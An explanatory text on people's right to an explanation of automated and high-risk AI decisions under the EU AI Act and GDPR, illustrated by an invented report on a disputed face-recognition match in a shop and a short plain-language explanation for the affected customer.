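Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that relied on one of the listed high-risk systems. The decision must affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, and they must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. There are exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

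The General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who had been refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company had to explain intelligibly which of her data it used and how, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. In face recognition, a similar explanation would tell a traveller whether taking off her glasses would change the result.

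This right applies only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A shop could argue that its guard made the decision. That argument is weaker if the guard simply follows the alert, because the court held in 2023 that a score can itself count as an automated decision when the person using it relies on it heavily. Neither right entitles anyone to a heat map or a network's weights.

### A specimen report for a disputed match

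The following invented report concerns the shop customer whom a camera system took for a shoplifter.

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Event | The system matched the customer's face (query image) to a stored photograph (reference image). A guard asked her to leave without comparing the two. |
| Software | Face matcher, version 4.2. The findings below apply only to this version. |
| Score and threshold | The score was 0.41 and the threshold 0.35, which the shop's security manager chose. The score is not a probability. |
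| Known error rates | At this threshold, the vendor measured one false match per 100,000 comparisons and three missed matches per 100. It used frontal photographs in good light. No one has measured the rates on the shop's own cameras. |
| Meaning for this shop | The collection holds 2,000 photographs, so about one innocent visitor in 50 triggers an alert. With 500 visitors a day, that makes ten false alerts. If one listed person also comes in each day, only about one alert in 11 is right. |
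| Map | CorrRISE, with 1,000 masks, marks the eyes and glasses in both photographs. Covering them in the query image lowers the score to 0.33, below the threshold. Covering an equal area of forehead lowers it to 0.39. |
| Tests passed | The same region stood out with new masks and with a blurred fill. Scrambling the network's weights destroyed the map. Removing the top-ranked pixels lowered this pair's score faster than removing random ones. |
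| Direct test | A new photograph of the customer without glasses scored 0.27 against the stored one, which is not a match. |
| Human check | Two examiners compared the photographs without seeing the score, the map or each other's answers. One concluded that they show different people, and the other was undecided. |
| What the evidence does not show | It does not prove that the customer is someone else, because a listed person might also fall below the threshold without her glasses. It does not show whether the network responded to the frames or to the eyes behind them. It does not show whether the person in the stored photograph ever stole anything. |

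The table suits a developer, an examiner or a court. The explanation for the customer could be four sentences long: "Our camera system reported that you resembled a person in a stored photograph. About ten out of eleven such reports in this shop are wrong, and our guard should have checked before speaking to you. The match depended on the area around your glasses, and a photograph of you without them did not match. You can dispute this record by writing to the manager, who will reply within a month."
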